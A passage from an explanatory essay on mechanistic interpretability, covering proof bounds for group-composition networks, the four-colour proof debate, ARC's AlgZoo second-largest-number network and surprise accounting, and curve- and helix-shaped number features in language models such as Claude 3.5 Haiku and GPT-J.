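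The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their account. In some, the neurons did not share a single direction, and those networks tended to perform slightly worse and have larger weights. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. The average bound was 91.7% for the other 55 networks, which account for nearly all of the overall average of 50.4%. The program therefore established almost nothing about the networks that the researchers did not understand.

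The account fits other groups less well. It did not fit 48% of the networks for permutations of four objects, or 78% of those for the 60 even permutations of five objects, whose vectors can form the corners of an icosahedron. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the S₅ networks they examined, although all of those networks give the right answers.

The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, but this does not refute it. All 100 networks had the pattern that Stander and colleagues described, and the account based on sets of vectors implies that pattern. But many networks could have the pattern and still give wrong answers. The coset account does not fix the values that a neuron assigns to different cosets or the exact weights from neurons to answers, so the program had to assume the worst about both. It found a small lead for the correct answer, but the possible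 error was much larger. As with the largest-of-four proofs, the bound may also be low partly because of how the account was translated into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

### Experiments that could not separate the accounts

Besides examining patterns in the weights, Stander and colleagues altered 128 trained networks in ways that their account predicted would either break them or leave them intact, and the results matched the predictions. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks that add numbers on a 53-hour clock. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole clock and 0 by itself, so the networks cannot be using cosets in the way the account describes.

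| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the number lists for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
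| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, but every change works in the same direction. ReLU(*x*) is half of *x* plus half of its absolute value. In a complete circuit of the kind Wu and colleagues describe, the *x* halves cancel out when the neurons' contributions are added, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value just doubles the useful part. Stander and colleagues found it strange that this replacement improved the networks' performance, and they counted it as evidence for cosets and against matrices. But the clock networks also improved, and they have no cosets that could explain it.

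These experiments were worth doing because they could have shown that the coset account was wrong. They could not confirm it, since they tested properties that several algorithms share. A more useful experiment would test a prediction that only one account makes. A good place to start is with wrong answers that only swap two people, because the matrix account predicts the same score for all of them, while the account based on seat numbers usually predicts different scores.

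### Why training leads to representations

None of the three accounts explains why a network would learn irreducible representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads to them in a setting where the neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, the networks see every possible pair during training, and the outputs start close to zero.

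Each of a neuron's three lists is a sum of parts, one for each irreducible representation. For a four-dimensional representation, the part is a 4 × 4 matrix of coefficients. He and colleagues show that, early in training, each part grows in proportion to the product of the corresponding parts of the other two lists. The total size of each list stays fixed, so when one part grows, the others shrink.

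They prove that every neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation, or with one and its mirror image if its matrices contain complex numbers. Training could in principle settle in other states, but some are reachable only from starting points that random initialisation has zero probability of choosing, and the rest are unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge.

The theorem also implies that the coefficient matrices become as simple as possible. Each can be written using two lists of numbers, which for a four-dimensional representation means eight numbers instead of 16. The matrix for the answers is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had already measured both properties in their ReLU networks, so the theory probably describes something that does not depend on squaring.

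The theorem does not yet explain how the neurons become organised. It does not require a neuron's numbers to be constant on cosets, or different neurons to share a direction and cover every pair of vectors. He and colleagues prove that the complete network gives the right answers for groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, but they rely on experiments for other groups.

The explanation He and colleagues give for which representations a network learns is also hard to reconcile with the S₅ results. At random initialisation, representations with more dimensions start with a larger share of each list, and in their experiments on permutations of four objects, more neurons adopted them. By this account, the two four-dimensional representations of S₅ should be equally likely to be learned, and the six-dimensional one, which ReLU networks never learned, should be more likely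 than either. Their networks were very wide, which probably reduces the disadvantage of a representation that needs hundreds of neurons.

### Trusting a bound without following the account

Few people who might have to audit a network know any representation theory. Almost anyone can understand one of the circuits when it is explained with seat numbers, but the others are harder to put in everyday terms, and a larger network might well have features that nobody can explain without specialised mathematics.

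Such an auditor can still rely on Wu and colleagues' program. Like the largest-of-four proofs, it gives a valid bound even if the explanation it is based on is wrong. If someone carelessly or dishonestly labels the neurons of a standard circuit as sign-standard, the program will build the wrong idealised network, calculate that its logits could be far from the real network's, and probably return a bound of zero.

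The auditor still has to trust the written argument that the program is valid, the code that implements it, and the computer's arithmetic. Wu and colleagues leave rounding errors out of their analysis. But the argument applies to every network of this design, so a competent mathematician needs to check it only once.

An auditor who relies on the program in this way knows that the network answers at least a certain share of the 14,400 pairs correctly. If the bound is high, they also know that the network behaves much like one built from the labels, though they may not know what the labels mean. They do not know how the network finds its answers, which pairs it gets wrong, how it would respond to damage, or how confident it is. Wu and colleagues tried to extend the method to confidence but got no meaningful bounds. Of the four tests of understanding, the auditor passes only part of the last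 one, because they can catch an exaggerated claim about accuracy but may miss a false explanation if the accuracy claimed with it is modest.

None of this is necessary for S₅, because the brute-force check takes only about a second and a half longer and gives the exact accuracy. The method is useful only when a network has too many possible inputs to try them all, and nobody has yet applied this account to such a network.

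### Proofs that no person can survey

Mathematicians have argued for half a century about what people gain from a proof they cannot follow. The best-known case is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and having a computer check them, which no person could do by hand in a reasonable time.

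The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can review all of it and confirm that it works. He argued that Appel and Haken's proof had a gap that only a computer experiment could fill, so accepting it meant accepting that people can know a mathematical theorem partly through experience, as they know facts in physics. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, and he asked how relying on a computer was different.

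Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability helps people check a proof but isn't part of what makes something a proof. On this view, computers have changed how mathematicians check proofs but not what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations by fallible people. If trusting a calculation makes a theorem empirical, many older theorems are empirical too.

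The critics have the stronger argument in the auditor's case. The Martians can rely only on Simon's reputation, but an auditor can ask somebody to examine the argument behind the program, rerun the program on a different computer or, for a network this small, compare its result with a brute-force check.

The mathematician William Thurston raised a different concern in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts that it was. He also thought the real purpose of mathematicians' work was to help people understand mathematics. More reliable checking does not address this concern. By 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner had written a version of the proof that Coq, a program for checking formal proofs, could verify down to the basic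 rules of logic. This removed most of the reasons to doubt the theorem, but the proof still relies on checking hundreds of configurations, which tell a reader little about why four colours are enough.

A formal version of the argument by Wu and colleagues would have the same strengths and limits. Auditors would not have to trust the researchers' algebra, but they would still need something like the five seat numbers to see why the correct answer always scores highest.

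## A 432-parameter network that has no full explanation yet

Finding the second-largest number in a list doesn't require group theory, but researchers who have studied a 432-parameter network that does it still cannot fully explain why it works as well as it does.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on the theory of AI safety, released the network in January 2026 as part of a collection called *AlgZoo*. The networks in the collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights) and were all trained on simple tasks. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to fully understand a language model with billions of parameters should first find it easy to understand a network with a few hundred. The largest network ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters.

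The networks that look for the second-largest number are recurrent, which means that they receive the numbers one at a time and update the same neurons after each one. If the inputs are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and **h**ₜ is the list of activations after *t* inputs, the whole network is

- **h**₀ = 0
- **h**ₜ = ReLU(*A* **h**ₜ₋₁ + **b** *x*ₜ)
- logits = *C* **h**ₙ

The table *A* holds the weights between neurons, the list **b** holds each neuron's weight for the new input, and the table *C* turns the final activations into one logit for each position in the input sequence. With 16 neurons and ten inputs, *A* has 256 entries, **b** has 16 and *C* has 160, for a total of 432 parameters.

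ARC measures accuracy on random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0. Since the inputs can be any real numbers, it is impossible to check every input, so verifying the network's behaviour depends more on an explanation of it than it did for networks that do modular (clock) addition.

### Two neurons and six wedges

The smallest of the three networks that ARC analyses has two neurons, two inputs and ten weights. It has to pick the second-largest input, which is the smaller of the two. The method is easiest to see in a tidied-up version that ARC built by hand. After processing both inputs, its first neuron holds ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and its second holds ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The logit for position 1 is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the logit for position 2 is the reverse. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the logits are 2 for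 position 1 and −2 for position 2, and the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but less even sizes, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. To explain why mistakes are so rare, ARC used the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. If each pair of inputs is a point on a plane, the switches divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the logit for position 2 minus the logit for position 1 is

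*D* = *a*₁*x*₁ − *a*₂*x*₂,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right if *D* is positive when *x*₁ is larger and negative when *x*₂ is larger.

Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal *x*₁ = *x*₂, and in these the sign of *D* depends only on which coefficient is larger. For instance, where *x*₁ is positive and *x*₂ is well above it, *a*₂ is larger than *a*₁, so *D* must be negative.

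The other two wedges contain the diagonal. *D* should change sign exactly on it, which requires *a*₁ and *a*₂ to be equal. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). In each wedge, the network's answer therefore changes along a line about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the diagonal. The two slivers between these lines and the diagonal together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian of the full 2π, or about one part in 13,000. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so this fraction is also the error rate, which is very close to the one ARC measured.

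Someone who has followed this can predict the network's answers without calculation and knows that it makes mistakes only when two numbers are within about one part in 2,000 of each other.

### Counting surprises

ARC calls the 1 in 13,000 figure a mechanistic estimate because it comes from reasoning about the weights. Sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming it behaves similarly on the rest, would take tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

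A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For example, one could estimate that a network choosing between ten answers is 10% accurate without looking at the network. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways. One compares an estimate's squared error with the error from sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, measures how much of the network's success still looks like a coincidence.

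ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) introduces the second method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either answer, so the surprise is 256 bits. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Taking this into account reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, but the explanation itself adds 1 bit, because the gate might have been an AND. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so for every input one half outputs TRUE, and so does the final OR. This explanation removes all the remaining surprise and takes 23 bits: 1 for the final gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pairing of ANDs with ORs.

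For the ten-parameter network, ARC first rescaled the neurons so that both input weights had size 1. This changes no output and costs nothing. Then it counted

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between neurons was larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient was larger in each of the four wedges away from the diagonal
- about 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each

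Deducing the wedges from the first set of checks adds no bits, because the deduction would hold for any weights that passed those checks. The estimate is almost exact and leaves practically no surprise, so the total is about 40 bits.

ARC's criterion for full understanding compares this total with the bits of optimisation that selected the network. If only one in 2⁴⁰ settings of the weights would work as well, training supplied 40 bits, and an explanation with 40 bits of surprise leaves no coincidences unexplained. A total of 400 bits would suggest that a better explanation exists. ARC concludes that it fully understands the ten-parameter network because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement. Nobody measured how much optimisation training supplied, so the criterion is less exact than the sum of 14, 4 and 22 suggests.

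ARC also treats brevity differently from Yip and colleagues, who rejected a full table of a layer's outputs as an explanation. ARC would accept such a table under its criterion if no other explanation had a lower total surprise, which might happen with a network that had memorised unrelated facts.

Checking wedges one at a time does not scale. Each step of a recurrent network acts like another layer, and the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC points out that the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is the most that training can have supplied. If each of the 432 weights takes 32 bits, an explanation that uses one bit per region exceeds that limit before it covers 14,000 regions. Checking every region would also take far longer than sampling.

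The 32-parameter network, which has four neurons and three inputs and is right for 98.5% of inputs, is already too deep for ARC to consider this approach adequate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together, and produced two estimates that differ in how many symmetries they use and how much computation they take. ARC found it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling, but it is less sure that it fully understands this network. From the analysis, ARC learned how to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

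### Five neurons with formulas

The 432-parameter network is right for 95.3% of inputs. ARC looked for features in it and found formulas for five of its 16 neurons, which it numbers from 0. Neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and the new input *x*. Once the neurons are rescaled, their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1, and each input updates them roughly as follows:

- neuron 2 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
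- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(*x* − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The neuron values on the right are from before the update. Suppose the inputs are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8. Both neurons start at 0, so the first input leaves neuron 2 at 0 and sets neuron 4 to 0.5. The second sets neuron 2 to 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and neuron 4 to 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The third sets neuron 2 to 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and neuron 4 to 0, because 0.8 − 1.2 is negative.

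Neuron 2 therefore equals the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 equals the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Their sum is always the running maximum.

Three more neurons build on these two:

- neuron 6 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 − *x*)
- neuron 7 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − *x*)
- neuron 1 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − *x*)

| Latest input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
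|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the running maximum, which in the last row is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number before the latest, here 1.2. Its value is 0 because 0.8 is the largest of the remaining numbers. Neuron 1 instead leaves out the number before that, here 0.5, and the result is still 0.4. So 1.2 must be the largest number and 0.8 the second-largest.

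The formula for neuron 1 looks arbitrary until the formulas for the other neurons are substituted into it. Before the new input arrives, neurons 2 and 4 add up to the running maximum. Neuron 7 is the running maximum minus the previous input, and neuron 6 is the same difference with one number left out of the maximum. The running maximum and the previous input both cancel in the sum, so neuron 1 equals the maximum with one number left out.

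ARC calls such a quantity a leave-one-out maximum. English has no word for "the largest number if you ignore the third from last", but the formula takes one line and requires only comparing numbers. It is also clear why the feature is useful, since ignoring the largest number gives the second-largest, while ignoring any other number leaves the maximum unchanged.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right for 99% of inputs. Much of the remaining 1% may occur because ReLU cannot produce a negative number, so the computed maxima never fall below 0. When at most one of the ten numbers is positive, which happens for 11 in every 1,024 random lists, the computed maximum without the largest number is 0 instead of the second-largest number.

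### The other eleven neurons

The trained network has 16 neurons, so it cannot contain a copy of the hand-built network, which has 22. ARC has not found counterparts in the hand-built network for most of the trained neurons. Most of the eleven neurons without formulas are densely connected, with few weights close enough to 0 to ignore. The five formulas are only approximate, and their errors grow for neurons that depend on other neurons, as neuron 1 does. ARC has not worked out how much these errors matter, so it cannot use what it knows to make a good estimate of the network's accuracy. By ARC's own standard, the explanation is incomplete.

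The network does not do much better on the four tests of understanding. Working out one answer by hand takes about 2,600 multiplications, which a patient person could finish in a day or two. Anyone who knows the task can predict the network's answer 95.3% of the time without knowing anything about its neurons, but they can't tell from the task alone which inputs it gets wrong.

Two readers tried to go further in the forum discussion of *AlgZoo*. One found that the input neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other neurons is close to

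*a* × *M* + *b* × max(*S*, 0),

where *M* is the largest number so far, *S* is the second-largest, and the coefficients *a* and *b* depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% for some subsets. ARC's formulas for neurons 1, 6 and 7 already have this form, because a leave-one-out maximum is either *M* or *S*, with *S* replaced by 0 if it is negative. The new formula adds neuron 8 and summarises the others more compactly. But the reader obtained the coefficients by fitting them to activations, understood only partly how the weights produce them, and had not looked at most of the other neurons.

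The second reader, Keane, studied the whole network. Removing almost any part of it badly damaged its accuracy, so the dense neurons do matter. In Keane's account, the 16 activations together follow a spiral over the steps, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position in the input list. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest and lets the network choose correctly between the two.

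If this is correct, part of the network works rather like the circles in modular addition, and someone who knows that work would find it easy to picture. The details are less compact, because Keane's calculation uses a different matrix for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, and ten positions give 90 such pairs. It also assumes that all the other inputs are zero. Keane found that setting them to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, so the network's mistakes depend on the numbers that the calculation leaves out. When another participant asked for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed, Keane posted further analysis but was unsure whether it met the request.

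### Explanations without human readers

ARC does not require an explanation to make sense to a person. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation as a text in a formal language that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would read the text and estimate how the network behaves. By contrast, ARC describes nearly all other interpretability research as seeking a partial, human understanding. ARC's earlier *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called explanations that people can comprehend a "significantly higher bar" than explanations of any kind.

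ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always match sampling when given a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. In the time it takes to run the network on some number of random inputs, the method must produce an estimate whose squared error is no larger than that of an average over those inputs. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It would consider it a major breakthrough if a method achieved this for the 432-parameter network and for noisy copies of it. The test includes the copies because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck.

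Ten thousand random inputs are enough to estimate this network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC is more interested in events that are too rare to appear in any sample. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ random inputs, but someone who knows about the three conditions and their independence can estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply. ARC believes the structure of real networks is too complicated for people to follow. If so, requiring that people be able to understand an explanation would rule out the explanations that could prevent such an event.

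ARC also considers proofs too strict for large networks, because they have to allow for the worst case. In a mechanistic estimate, ARC instead assumes that small errors are unrelated unless somebody points out a connection. For the network that finds the largest of several numbers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were.

This is a sensible goal, but it is different from human understanding. A person who receives only the estimate learns a number and nothing about how the network finds the second-largest input. An auditor gets even less assurance than from a compact proof, because a mechanistic estimate can be too high or too low, and ARC accepts that a newly discovered pattern in the weights may overturn it. *AlgZoo* acknowledges the difference by describing ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".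 The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same research, instead presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

ARC also found that an explanation could satisfy its first version of the principle just by stating the network's average output. The revised version requires the method to estimate the average well for many randomly chosen settings of part of the input. This is closer to the idea that understanding consists of abilities, though here an algorithm has them. A person could still use the algorithm to check claims. For example, an auditor could check whether neuron 4 hardly affects accuracy by estimating the accuracy with that neuron removed, without knowing anything about running maxima.

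No such algorithm exists yet for networks like these. In an overview written in a personal capacity, one ARC researcher concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The method approximates the distribution of activations at each layer from the distribution at the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it relies on random weights, and ARC says that its methods break down as networks get deeper. The 432-parameter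 network is trained, has only 16 neurons and applies ReLU at ten successive steps, all of which make it harder for these methods to handle.

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited others to improve on these results. The contest again started with random networks because trained ones are "remarkably hard". According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the phase that began in June used networks 32 layers deep, four times as deep as those in the warm-up, and brought the total prize money to more than $150,000.

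The rules allow any method, and at least one successful entry required no understanding of the networks. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. The entry runs each network on a fixed set of inputs, spaced so that averaging the outputs gives the right answer for any sufficiently simple function. The set does not depend on the weights, so the same inputs could be used for any network with the same input size.

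## Curves and helices as descriptions of number features in language models

Language models learn from ordinary text and have billions of weights, so nobody expects to write down a formula for a whole model. Researchers have had more success describing single features. Some of the clearest features represent numbers, such as the character count of a line of text or a number in a sum. Researchers describe these features as curves, and all of the descriptions are approximate.

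### Knowing when a line is full

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict such text, a language model has to judge whether the next word fits on the line. People can see the margin, but the model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each replaced by a code number. This number doesn't indicate how many characters the token contains.

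In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46.

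The model therefore needs the number of characters so far on the line, the width of the lines and the length of the next word, none of which appears in its input. The researchers tested it on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, it usually broke lines in the right places.

### The curve of character counts

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the resulting 150 points did not lie on a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the points, and in those dimensions the points formed a twisting curve, which resembles a helix when plotted in the three most important dimensions. A linear formula fitted to the activations still predicts the count well, explaining 98.5% of its variation. This shows that someone can read the count off with a linear formula, but not that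 the model stores it along one direction, with larger activations for longer lines.

On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish or counts at the far end would need enormous activations. Giving every count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise in which neighbouring counts have similar activations, counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and counts further apart still become slightly similar again.

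The researchers reproduced these ripples in a simulation of 100 points in six dimensions, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. This result makes the shape less mysterious but also weaker evidence about what the model does, because any ordered quantity packed into a few dimensions might produce a similar curve. Other researchers have found such curves for colours, dates and years.

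The curve is more informative when considered with the attention heads that use it. At the newline (the invisible character that ends a line), the model represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve. Matching points on the two curves reach only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Certain heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. This would be impossible if both quantities lay on straight lines, because multiplying them would give a score that kept growing as they increased.

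One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and the heads' combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. When given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicted the wrong next word.

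### Changing the count inside the model

To find out whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed its main dimensions from one early layer. This greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum example, they also replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts. Doing this in only the curve's six dimensions, in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining, which can be represented in only two dimensions.

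They also tried to disrupt the model's predictions by editing the prompt instead of the activations. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous newline, but in files that list changes to source code they sometimes attend to the string @@ instead, where a count might need to restart. Inserting @@ into the aluminum example caused those heads to attend to it and disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, which had been 79% likely. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. With most of them, a newline usually remained the most likely prediction, but a few, mostly ones common in code, had a much larger effect.

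This illusion is good evidence for the account of the heads, but a reader who knew every point on the curve would have had no reason to suspect the string @@. The researchers found it by looking at what the same heads did in other kinds of text.

### Twelve labels or one angle

Gurnee and colleagues started with a dictionary of 10 million features that a crosscoder had learned from the model's activations. Ten of these features respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases, and two or three features are typically active at once. Combining the ten features reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks.

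The ten features and the curve are therefore two descriptions of the same object. The hours on a clock are a smaller example of how such descriptions differ. They are twelve points evenly spaced around a circle, and we can identify each point either by its own label or by its angle from the top, which is 30° times the hour.

Suppose a network has to move each point forward by three hours. It can do this with one rule, adding 90° to the angle, whereas labels would require twelve rules (1 becomes 4, 2 becomes 5, and so on). If *x* is a point's distance to the right of the centre and *y* its distance above it, adding 90° turns (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, −*x*). For example, 12 o'clock is (0, 1), which becomes (1, 0), or 3 o'clock. The same rule moves half past one to half past four, although neither has a label.

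Fewer labels can also work if they can be partly active. With labels only at 12, 3, 6 and 9, the point at 1 o'clock is 0.87 of "12" plus 0.5 of "3". This is roughly how ten features can cover 150 character counts. But a reader who has only a list of features and their connections may not notice that the features form a circle, or that many connections together amount to a single rotation.

Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". The description in terms of features is true, and they consider it a real achievement, but it makes the computation look more complicated than it is. For the heads that detect the end of the line, it is a table of which counts go with which widths, which the curve description replaces with one rotation.

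The description of the character curve can't be shortened as much as the one in the clock example because the curve has no equally simple formula. Specifying its 150 points in six dimensions takes 900 numbers. Regular waves explained up to 10% less of the variation than the best general-purpose dimensions, partly because the curve is less finely spaced at higher counts. A reader can easily remember only its general shape and the rotation.

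The researchers also struggled to find the curve without the features. Their first attempt to analyse the model made little progress because they did not know that it represented count and width separately or that it kept the width only at newlines. Even with the features, they found dozens vaguely related to line breaks and could distinguish their roles only by testing them on specially made text. They describe the result as an existence proof more than a general recipe.

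Researchers disagree about how reliably feature dictionaries represent curves. In a toy model, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that a dictionary can slightly improve its score by dividing a circle into ever more pieces, possibly representing rarer features less well as a result. Gurnee and colleagues did not see this for character counts, where dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar ranges. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a dictionary can reproduce activations accurately without recovering a coherent curve. The paper also presents a method that groups features into curves without anyone specifying the quantity in advance, and reports that the method found some new curves. If methods like this work well, people may no longer need to guess the quantity before simplifying the description.

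### The count in other models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders cannot repeat the original experiments. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. It used 1,000 documents, all wrapped at 150 characters, and found smooth curves in most of the models.

A linear formula explained 87% of the variation in the count for Google's Gemma 2 9B but only 36% for OpenAI's older GPT-2. GPT-2 models also rarely predicted newlines correctly. The largest scored 19.7%, compared with 63.8% for Pythia-410m, a smaller model from another family. T-Tech suspects that accuracy depends more on the training text than on model size. The layers where the count was easiest to read also came later than in Claude, and were never the first two.

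This is useful evidence that the curve occurs in more than one model, but it does not confirm the mechanism, because T-Tech did not alter any activations. Every line had the same width, so the number of characters so far almost determined the number remaining, and the measurements could not separate the two. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position, and someone reading only the descriptions would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

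### Adding numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give an explicit formula for another number feature. They tested three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three models treat each number in these sums, including the answer, as a single token.

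According to their formula, the activations for a number *a* are a weighted combination of

- *a* itself
- cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The period *T* is how far one counts to go once round a circle. Period 10 gives the last digit, and period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Period 100 and the straight-line term *a* give the number's approximate size. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and here four circles share one line. The formula uses nine quantities, although one, the sine for period 2, is zero for every whole number.

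To test the formula, the researchers gave GPT-J one sum and inserted activations from another. If the sum was 12 + 35, for example, they might replace the activations for 12 with those for 47 and measure how much the logit for 82 rose. Inserting the complete activations raised the logit of the new sum's answer by an average of 8.34 at the most effective layer. The values given by the formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine best general-purpose dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain its result.

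Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J uses the helices. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the input. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. They call the method a clock, after the trigonometric account of modular addition in small networks. But they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and the same step caused most of the dispute about small networks. Their evidence is stronger for the helical representation than for the clock algorithm.

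The description becomes much longer when it includes individual neurons. GPT-J completed 80% of the test sums using 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, with the others set to their average values. The researchers described the input to each of these neurons with waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. Each neuron's formula contains 27 fitted numbers, so the whole set needs about 124,000. That is far fewer than the roughly 19 million weights that feed these neurons, but more than twelve times the number of answers in the addition table.

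### Addition by many partial rules

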